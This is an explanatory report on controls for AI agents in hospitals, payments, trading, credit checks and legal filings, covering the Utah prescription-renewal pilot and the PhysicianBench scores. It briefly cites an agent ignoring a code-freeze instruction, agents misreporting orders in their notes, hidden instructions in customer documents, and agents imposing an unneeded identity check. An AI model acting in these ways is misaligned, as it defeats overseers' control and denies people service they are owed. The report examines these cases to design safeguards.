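Software can do part of this work before a decision takes effect. Guda and colleagues propose a procedure that gathers all the entries for a case and looks for missing numbers, policies or tool results. If the evidence is incomplete, the case goes to a person. They prove that the procedure detects violations of their rules, but they assume that no action bypasses the logging system. So the auditor also has to start from the bank statement, which the agent cannot edit, and look for the record behind each payment.

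Finding the cause of an error can be difficult even with good logs. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. If the wholesaler finds a wrong payment, a reviewer may therefore have to rerun the decision, changing one input at a time. This is possible only if the wholesaler has kept the inputs and can still run the same model version.

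## Medicine: orders, prescriptions and hospital workflows

A signed order is the medical counterpart of a released payment, because it makes a pharmacy, laboratory or ward do something to a patient. An agent with access to a record system can do a lot of useful work without signing orders, so a hospital's policy should separate three kinds of action.

| Kind of action | Examples | Effect of a mistake | Who completes it |
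|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Book an appointment, fill in an insurance form | Usually wasted time, but a wrongly cancelled scan can delay a diagnosis | The agent, after automatic checks |
| Drafted order | Prepare a prescription or a request for a blood test | None until somebody releases the order | The agent |
| Executed order | Send the prescription to the pharmacy | The patient may take the wrong drug | A clinician |

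Under a draft-and-queue rule, the agent may draft any order, but only a clinician can release it. The hospital can enforce this with access rights. In the FHIR format, a medication order has a status field whose values include "draft" and "active", so the hospital can let the agent's login create drafts and let only clinicians' logins make them active. Instructing the agent to wait for a signature would be weaker, because an agent can ignore an instruction, as happened with the code freeze at Replit.

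Suppose an agent drafts an antibiotic prescription for a urinary infection. Software checks the dose and the patient's allergies, then puts the draft in the duty physician's queue with the laboratory result and the allergy list. The physician releases, edits or rejects it. Just before release, the software rereads the patient's record in case a new kidney test result has arrived. If the physician does not respond, the draft goes to a second person, as with a payment, and never becomes active automatically.

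The rule depends on the physician noticing errors, and the trials with planted errors showed how often physicians miss them. A queue also contains only the orders that the agent drafted, so if the agent omits a blood test, the physician has no order to reject.

### How well agents do physicians' work

In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents complete this kind of work without help. They adapted 100 tasks in 21 specialties from real cases in which a primary care physician asked a specialist for written advice. Each task runs on a test record system that holds a real patient's record, with the identity removed and some details altered. The agent has 14 tools for searching the record, ordering drugs and tests, making referrals, booking appointments, messaging patients and writing notes. A task takes 27 tool calls on average.

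The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of its checkpoints. For a patient with an irregular heartbeat, the checkpoints might cover whether the agent found the relevant diagnoses, calculated the stroke risk correctly, ordered the right treatment and wrote a sound note. Software checks whether the orders are in the record, and a language model grades much of the reasoning and the notes. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks.

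The table shows five of the 12 models tested, including the best open one, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

| Model | Tasks completed in a single run | Tasks completed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% |

These models date from the first months of 2026, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

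GPT-5.5 completed 46% of tasks, about what an agent would complete if it independently passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, since tasks averaged 6.7 checkpoints. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often, they reached roughly the right plan but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. GPT-5.5's score therefore does not mean that more than half of its orders were dangerous.

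The results for three runs suggest that success depends heavily on the task. If GPT-5.5 had the same 46.3% chance of success on every task, it would complete only about 10% of them three times in a row, but it completed 28%. A hospital might therefore find some kinds of task that an agent handles dependably, but would need more than three runs to identify them. The later section on benchmark results covers a study that repeated the same clinical orders many times.

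Averaged over the models, about half of all failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, and 19% concerned carrying out actions. In the most common action failure in the closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the agent wrote the correct order in its note but never created it in the system. This error is especially dangerous under draft-and-queue, because a physician who reads "blood test ordered" in the note may not look for the missing draft. Software can catch it by comparing the orders in the note with the drafts in the queue.

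PhysicianBench did not test agents working with a physician, so its scores don't predict how a draft-and-queue system would perform. Its tasks are also much broader than the one Utah has given an AI system, which is renewing prescriptions a clinician has already written.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular state rules for a company so that the state can study an AI product in use. In October 2025 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, which offers a health chatbot and video visits with physicians. The prescription renewal service opened in January 2026.

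The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title, describes how the system renews prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent version of the prescription. Next, it asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it still works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that are due. If everything fits the guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

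The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, including medicines for blood pressure, diabetes, depression and contraception. The state later removed two, a headache drug containing butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, which would leave 190.

A memorandum by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) describes the barred classes as controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last class is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the same memorandum gives as an example of one for which recent kidney results matter.

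Several events send a case to a physician:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.
- The case is outside the guidelines or too complex, or the information conflicts.
- The patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug.
- The patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

If the system cannot match the patient to the prescription, it stops and gives the patient an address for technical support. Stopping protects against fraud, but a patient who has nearly run out of tablets still needs another way to get them.

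### Three phases, and two conflicting accounts

The agreement reduces physicians' review in steps.

| Phase | Cases, as first agreed | Review by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase one is a draft-and-queue system. In phase two the system acts alone, and a physician can correct a mistake only afterward. The pharmacy may still be able to cancel the renewal, and someone can phone the patient, but nobody can reverse the effect of tablets already taken. The speed of the review therefore matters, but the agreement sets no deadline for it.

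Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) counts the first 250 cases separately in each drug class, but the signed agreement counts the first 250 patients overall. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

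The change makes the test much stricter. If blood thinners made up 4% of renewals, the first 250 cases would include only about ten of them, too few to reveal much about a drug that can cause serious bleeding. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group leaves phase one. Even 250 cases without an error could not rule out an error rate of about 1%, as the later section on deployment evidence explains.

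Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in phase two, but under the agreement, physicians review every case in that phase and sampling begins only in phase three.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and at least one physician agreed with the system in 97% of all recommended renewals.

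For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Renewal recommended, first physician agreed | 655 |
| Renewal recommended, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renewal recommended, neither agreed | 22 |
| Sent to a physician, who found this appropriate | 193 |
| Sent to a physician, who found this overly cautious | 87 |

Neither outlet reports the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The precision of the 91% figure depends heavily on that number. If the 91% came from 100 recommendations, the true rate would probably lie between 84% and 95%, and if it came from 1,000, between 89% and 93%. The data also came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state had started an independent review by the time Fierce Healthcare reported.

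The 97% agreement rate is generous because the second physician saw only the cases to which the first had objected, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 accepted renewals and wanted more information in 9% of them, at least one physician would have objected to about 17% of the system's recommendations.

Physicians disagree among themselves, so perfect agreement between them and the system is not a realistic standard. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. This is some evidence that the system's judgment resembles that of Doctronic's physicians. But the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the system had collected. If the system failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the reviewer might not know anything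 was missing.

An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about three months, during which nobody reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in the cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. An outside team tested the system by attacking it and found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefits patients, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

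The reviewing physician considered about three in ten escalations unnecessary. The state welcomed this overcaution. According to Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), which reproduces part of the results, the state would like less of it in the long term but is not in a hurry. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would weaken the evidence, because the 91% figure applies to the system before tuning. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher cited by TechTarget, similarly warns that vendors may change an accepted tool considerably without facing the original level of scrutiny.

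### The physicians' objections

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme to be suspended immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service opened. It argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, since a physician may need to adjust the dose, check for side effects or notice that the drug no longer works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment could spend months or years on an outdated treatment.

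A day later, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time. This is a good answer to the call for immediate suspension, but the board's argument about clinical judgment applies mainly to the later phases, when no physician sees a renewal before the patient gets the drug.

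In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone cannot show that the system is safe to act independently in those later phases. It said an evaluation should also look for missed problems, medication errors, wrongly refused renewals and unequal effects on different groups of patients. The college warned that reviewers may trust the system too readily, and asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence supports them.

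Little such evidence existed at the start. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

### What the system cannot see

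Much of the dispute concerns medical records. Surescripts lists the drugs a patient has received but does not reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a specialist's note that the patient should stop a drug. In its 6 May memorandum, the office acknowledges that this information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

The office also argues that ordinary care is often no better informed. Clinicians may approve a queue of refill requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. The comparison is fair but has limits, some of which appear in the memorandum. A pharmacist talks to the patient and may know their history. Also, a Utah emergency refill covers 30 days or the amount last dispensed, whereas Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90 days.

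Requiring full records would also exclude people who need the service. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and running out of a blood pressure drug is dangerous too. The office therefore recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would have to encourage patients, on their first or second visit, to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and would have to record the reason if a patient declined.

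The office proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, the patient would answer questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and a yes to any of them would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would cover only 30 days, and the patient would need to see a physician at about day 90 and have current laboratory values on file. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, the office wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These proposals sort drugs by the harm a mistake could do, as a conservative policy should. In making them, the office partly conceded the critics' point that a conversation and a prescription history are not always enough.

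In the memorandum, the office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the denial removed and the cap lifted for renewals. Otherwise, a patient harmed when the system wrongly renewed a prescription could have had trouble getting compensation from Doctronic.

### The position in late 2026

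Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months into the partnership. The 12-month term ran until October 2026, and the office says in its published answers that any continuation requires a decision. The office can grant up to two 12-month extensions. It now meets regularly with a working group of the medical board, and approved outside evaluators will examine new proposals.

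Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots. August AI and Legion Health also renew existing prescriptions, in Legion's case for some psychiatric drugs. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes new pilots for acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined.

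Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than renewals because its system can diagnose a patient and recommend a new prescription. It may recommend only low-risk topical treatments, such as creams, and must block or escalate cases involving minors, pregnancy or severe acne. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To advance, the system needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed mandatory stops. A severe adverse event must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours and returns the system to full human review.

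Legion's threshold is even higher. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion needs more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's signed agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Its 91% from first reviewers would miss both of the newer thresholds, and even the 97% would miss Legion's. The pilots may count disagreements differently, so this does not show that Doctronic's system is worse. But setting a threshold in advance prevents a company and its regulator from deciding afterwards that whatever rate they got is good enough.

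### Federal rules on medical devices

A system like Doctronic's may be illegal under federal law even if a state permits it. States regulate who may practise medicine, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software that advises health professionals from device regulation if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that renews a prescription with no clinician involved cannot meet that condition, so draft-and-queue can affect a product's legal status as well as its safety.

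Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which would make the state responsible for regulating it. Some experts think it falls under the FDA's authority, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and the executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The agreement leaves all federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs.

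Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene for now. This is a decision about enforcement, not a finding that the system is safe or exempt, and the agency could reverse it. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would give such systems a firmer legal basis by allowing AI to prescribe FDA-approved drugs. According to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the bill would still require authorisation under state law for the drug involved.

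## Finance: payments, trading and customer checks

A trading program may send thousands of orders a minute, so a person can't approve each one the way a clinician can in a hospital. Financial firms therefore also rely on limits that software enforces, many of them older than language models. These limits should be tighter or looser depending on how much harm a delay does, which differs between paying a bill, trading shares and accepting a new customer.

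### Payments: limits, payees and separate duties

A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total loss from repeated mistakes. If a company's agent may pay up to €2,000 at a time and a fault makes it pay 100 false invoices overnight, the company can lose €200,000. If a second cap limits the day's total to €10,000, and someone compares the payments with the bank statement every morning, the loss is at most €10,000. The largest possible loss is the daily cap times the number of days before anyone notices, so the same cap allows a loss of €30,000 between a Friday check and a Monday one. The daily cap must apply to the combined payments of all agents that use the account, because ten agents with separate caps can lose ten times as much.

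A list of approved payees limits where the money can go. It has to contain account numbers as well as names, because a fraudster can combine a real supplier's name with a different account. As with the wholesaler's agent, the login that releases payments should not be able to add payees. Giving the two jobs to two agents separates them less well than giving them to two people, because a forged email may well mislead both agents if they run on the same model and both read it. A person should confirm each new account by calling a number the company already had on file.

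An agent should also have its own login. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that criminals increasingly steal the logins of brokers' representatives, which give access to every account a representative handles. An agent using a representative's login could reach all of those accounts, even if its task concerned only one.

### Signed purchase mandates

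When a consumer's agent shops online, the shop and the payment company need evidence that the customer authorised the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this evidence through mandates, digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

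The current version of AP2, described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate proves to the shop that the agent may buy particular items. A payment mandate proves to the credential provider, the company that supplies the card or account details, that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a hash of the basket that the shop has signed, so the agent cannot use permission for one basket to buy another.

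If the customer is present, they see the final basket and approve it. If they are absent, an invented purchase might go like this:

1. The customer asks the agent to buy a certain printer for at most €200 from either of two shops.
2. A trusted screen, which may not use a language model, shows these conditions. The customer signs them as open mandates. The mandates include the agent's cryptographic key, so that no other agent can use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
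3. The agent finds the printer for €185. The shop signs the basket, and the agent signs closed mandates for exactly that basket.
4. The shop and the credential provider check the signatures and conditions in ordinary code. If the price had risen to €205, the check would have failed.
5. The shop and its payment processor return receipts.

Like a gate, a mandate places the limit outside the model, but it enforces only the conditions the customer has signed. If the mandate does not require compatibility, the purchase of a printer that does not work with the customer's computer still passes every check. A mandate to buy "office supplies up to €2,000" would restrict the agent very little.

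An agent could also use one permission to make several purchases. To prevent this, AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected. This rule relies on the shopping agent to comply, but AP2 elsewhere treats agents as potential attackers, so the credential provider should keep its own record of used mandates. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the customer approved and what each company received, but AP2 does not specify who bears the loss.

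### Trading: limits before an order leaves

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance
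- orders with an abnormal price or size
- orders that appear to be duplicates

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The rule makes no exception for orders generated by an AI agent, so if an investment fund's agent trades through a broker, its orders must stay within the broker's limits. But these limits mainly protect the broker and the market. An agent could put all of a client's savings into one risky share without exceeding any of them, so whoever runs the agent needs separate limits for each client.

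The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US trading in listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router ran on eight servers. A technician installed new code on seven and missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it.

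The old code used a count of the shares already traded to determine when an order was complete. Knight had moved that count elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the old code, so the server kept trading after orders were filled. In about 45 minutes, it made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, which eventually cost Knight roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight had several controls, but none of them stopped the orders.

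| Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Maximum distance from the market price | It did not cover these orders, which had arrived before the market opened |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares | It had no link to software that could block orders |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | It relied on a person watching, did not show the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy |
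| 97 automatic emails about an error before the market opened | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

A simple check at the router's exit could have prevented most of the damage. Suppose a customer orders $Q$ shares. If $F$ shares have already traded and $O$ are in orders still waiting at an exchange, the program should send a further order for $q$ shares only if

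$$F + O + q \le Q.$$

The SEC noted that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Including waiting orders ($O$) matters because a fast program can send many orders before the first one trades, and Knight's position limits ignored waiting orders. The check also needs its own count, so that it doesn't depend on information from other parts of the system. Another part of Knight's system had recognised that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

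### A kill switch, and who may override a limit

The market access rule does not mention a kill switch, a control that immediately disconnects a trading system. The requirement to have one comes from how the SEC applied the rule to Knight, which had no procedure for halting the router. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that brokers need controls that halt a system when its own behaviour is abnormal.

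Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. At one point, they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there as well. When a trading agent malfunctions, its operators should disconnect it first, then cancel its open orders, and only then look for the cause. A person should decide what to do with the shares the agent has already bought, because selling them quickly may add to the loss.

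A needless halt also does harm, since customers' orders go unfilled while prices move. If each needless halt cost a broker $500,000 (an invented figure), 920 of them would cost as much as Knight lost. Knight's loss is an extreme case, but the comparison suggests that a broker should accept many false alarms when setting its automatic halt.

Some suspicious orders do not justify a halt. In its *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order outright, from soft blocks, which staff can release after reviewing the order. FINRA recommends recording the reason for each release and having a supervisor check it. It has also found firms that raised a limit for one day without making sure it returned to its old value.

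An agent should not be able to release its own blocked orders or raise its own limits. A broker also cannot leave control of those limits to the agent's supplier. FINRA has criticised firms that relied on vendors' tools without understanding how the controls worked.

### Customer checks: evidence and reasons for refusal

Banks and lenders have to establish who a new customer is, a process called know your customer (KYC). Lenders also decide whether to offer credit. An agent can collect the evidence and propose to accept the applicant, refuse them or refer the case to a person. A conservative policy lists the evidence that each outcome requires, such as a valid identity document and a current credit file. If any of this evidence is missing, the case goes to a person, because missing evidence does not show that the applicant is a fraud or a bad risk. The experiments with skipped verification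 tools showed that software also has to confirm that the agent ran the checks.

Some parts of a financial decision do not need a model. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer recommends a fixed rule for enforcing a policy against accepting businesses in a particular country, and an agent for work such as reading an invoice in another language. Wehmeyer is chief executive of Taktile, which sells software for financial decisions.

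Under US Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as Guda and colleagues explain. Suppose an agent refuses an applicant because the employer on a pay slip does not match the credit file, but the refusal letter gives low income as the reason. The lender would break the rule even if the refusal was justified. Lenders should therefore take the reason from the recorded checks that determined the outcome, rather than ask the model to explain the decision afterwards.

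The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this requirement to AI in a 2023 circular. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the requirement remains in Regulation B.

The reason for a decision is harder to establish when several agents work together. One may retrieve documents, another interpret them and a third combine the results. Guda and colleagues found that they had to record the messages between agents, because they could not tell from logs of each model's inputs and outputs which document had contributed to which decision.

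### A deployment in consumer credit

Guda and colleagues base their study on agents they deployed for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on a US consumer credit product. Previously, staff and fixed rules handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day without human review. The rest went to a person and finished within a week.

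Four controls worked broadly as intended, though most had a cost.

| Control | Reported benefit | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, credit-file and policy checks in a fixed order | Records supported the reasons given for refusals | About one in five cases still needed a person |
| Only policy versions that a person had approved | Each request for extra verification could be traced to a policy | New rules took effect late |
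| Case number on every tool call | Auditors could reconstruct a whole case | The team had to change and retest every tool |
| Removal of personal data before anything reached the model | The outside model provider received no customer documents | Unusual cases lacked the details the model needed |

The last control also reduces the risk from hidden instructions in a customer's documents, because the model receives only selected fields. Some risk remains, since an applicant can still put misleading text in one of those fields.

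The most serious failure involved an outdated policy. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents kept requiring it because the new version of the policy was still waiting for approval. Internal audit found the problem, which the system's monitoring had missed. Requiring the check created a possible breach of US rules against unfair treatment, even though it may have looked cautious.

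Guda and colleagues propose sending affected cases to a person while a new policy awaits approval. But human review took up to a week, so some applicants might wait longer for a reviewer than the unnecessary check would have taken. Approving policies faster would help them more. The study describes the approval step in one passage as a fix made after this failure and in another as its cause, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

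The second failure was that tool logs existed but nobody could connect them to individual cases. The study's introduction attributes this discovery to internal audit too, but a later table attributes it to the work of adding case numbers. The third failure, found in reviews of access rights, was that the agents' first logins allowed far more than their tasks required. None of these findings came from simulated attacks, so a company that tests its agents only by attacking them could miss all three.

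A third failure could not be fixed within the product's budget. The security check required both a working phone number and a working email address, and about one in nine applicants had only one of them. Out of 1,000 applicants, roughly 111 could never enter the process, 711 got a result the same day and 178 went to a person. The headline figure of four in five is the share of same-day results among applicants who could enter the process.

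The people who built the system wrote the study, and the lender's records are confidential. It does not report how many accepted applicants were frauds or how many honest ones the system refused. The study is good evidence about which controls were practical and what they cost, but it cannot show whether the agents made better decisions than the old process did.

### What regulators say about agents

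FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its report of 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Guda and colleagues describe the report's guardrails for agents as required, but DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) indicates that the report presents them as measures firms may want to consider. A month later, FINRA was still asking firms how they approached agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

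FINRA's latest report, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. Almazora lists the report's suggestions, which include narrow access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. A broker that followed the last suggestion literally could let an agent prepare a trade or payment but not release it, as under a hospital's draft-and-queue rule. Unlike the market access rule, these suggestions are not binding.

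US banks have less specific guidance. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, meaning the risk of loss from faulty or misused models. Guda and colleagues report that the new version, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It refers banks to their general risk management instead. The exclusion does not exempt banks' agents from laws such as Regulation B.

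EU data protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court held that this restriction can cover a credit score itself if a lender relies heavily on it. The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses creditworthiness as high-risk, but not software used only to detect fraud.

Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, have both described AI as a threat to financial stability, according to *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026). The concerns include high share prices, borrowing by small investors and weak cybersecurity. The limits one firm sets on its agents cannot address all of these, because many firms' agents could sell the same shares at once even if each stayed within its limits.

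### When refusing costs more than fraud

The wholesaler's calculation in the first section compared payment delays with losses. A company can reduce both by holding the first payment to a new account and letting payments to regular suppliers through. A new customer has no payment history, so a lender may be tempted to refuse anyone who looks doubtful.

Suppose an invented lender earns €200 from each honest customer and loses €3,000 to each fraud. If an applicant has a chance $p$ of being a fraud, accepting them has an expected cost of $3{,}000p$ and refusing them costs $200(1-p)$ in lost profit. Refusing is cheaper when

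$$p > \frac{200}{200 + 3{,}000} = 6.25\%.$$

At a 10% risk, the lender would therefore refuse, although nine in ten of those applicants are honest. But a review might cost only €20. The table compares the expected costs for such an applicant, assuming the reviewer accepts every honest applicant.

| Decision at a 10% risk of fraud | Expected cost to the lender |
|---|---|
| Accept | €300 |
| Refuse | €180 |
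| Review, reviewer catches every fraud | €20 |
| Review, reviewer catches half of the frauds | €170 |

Even with the weaker reviewer, review costs slightly less than automatic refusal. With a perfect reviewer, review is the cheapest choice for any risk between about 0.7% and 90%. A lender without enough staff to review that many people should compare the cost of hiring more with the profit lost by refusing honest customers.

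The calculation also leaves out the applicant's loss. If a refusal costs an honest person €300, perhaps because they have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, the total cost of refusing at a 10% risk rises to €450, more than the cost of accepting. A similar omission may affect the one in nine applicants in the study by Guda and colleagues. The lender decided against a separate route for them because it would have cost more than the product could support, but that comparison leaves out what the applicants lost.

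Wrong refusals are hard to measure because a refused customer never gets the chance to repay. Wehmeyer warns that a lender can increase the share of cases it automates while approving more bad loans, and recommends tracking how often people correct the agent. That rate can also be misleading, because it falls both when the agent improves and when reviewers stop looking closely, and it leaves out refusals that no person sees. A lender can estimate how many refusals are wrong by having staff review a random sample of them without being told what the agent decided.

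## Law: filings, citations and advice

A law firm's agent can search case law and draft documents without binding anyone. The risk begins when something leaves the firm in a client's name, because a court or an opponent may act on it before anyone notices a mistake.

| Event | Effect | Can anyone undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a document with a court | Puts facts and arguments before a judge in the client's name | A lawyer can correct it, but the judge may already have relied on it | A lawyer |
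| Serving a document on the other side | Can start deadlines and reveal confidential information | Nobody can make the opponent forget what they read | A lawyer |
| Conceding a point or accepting an offer | Gives up a right or creates a contract | Rarely without the consent of the court or the opponent | The client, on a lawyer's advice |
| Missing a deadline | May end the claim or let the opponent win by default | Only if the court allows it | Nobody, so software has to warn a lawyer in time |

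A firm can miss a deadline by doing nothing, and every gate that holds back a document makes this more likely. If a check fails closed on a claim form on the last permitted day, the client may lose the claim, whereas the same failure on a payment means the supplier gets the money late. The agent should therefore finish its draft early, for example five working days before the deadline, and the program should pass the draft to a second lawyer if the first has not responded within two working days. The firm can also keep a short request for more time ready to sign.

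Late drafts weaken review too. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a local lawyer received a brief at the last minute. The brief cited authorities that AI had invented. The judge found that the local lawyer and two other lawyers had broken conduct rules, and fined the other two $3,000 each.

### Five checks before a filing

Courts in the United States and England partly follow earlier decisions, so lawyers cite those decisions to support their arguments. Before filing an agent's draft, a firm can run four checks on each citation and then have a lawyer sign the document.

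| Check | What software can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | Whether a database has a decision with this name, court, date and number | Whether a missing decision is invented or only absent from the database |
| The quotation matches | Whether these exact words appear in the decision | Whether the words left out change the meaning |
| The decision supports the proposition | Little, though a second model can flag doubtful cases | Whether the passage is part of the court's ruling and the facts are similar enough |
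| It is still good law | Which later decisions cite it, and whether a statute has changed | Whether a later decision undermines this particular point |
| A named lawyer signs | Whether a signature covers this exact version | Whether the document is fit to file |

A draft can cite real decisions and still misquote or misdescribe them. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who attributed invented quotations to real decisions. His correction removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the decisions, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

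Lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, deleted invented decisions but kept the statements of law those decisions had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The penalties and fees came to $110,204, the largest sum Vaquill found in a US case involving a lawyer.

### From one case to more than 2,000

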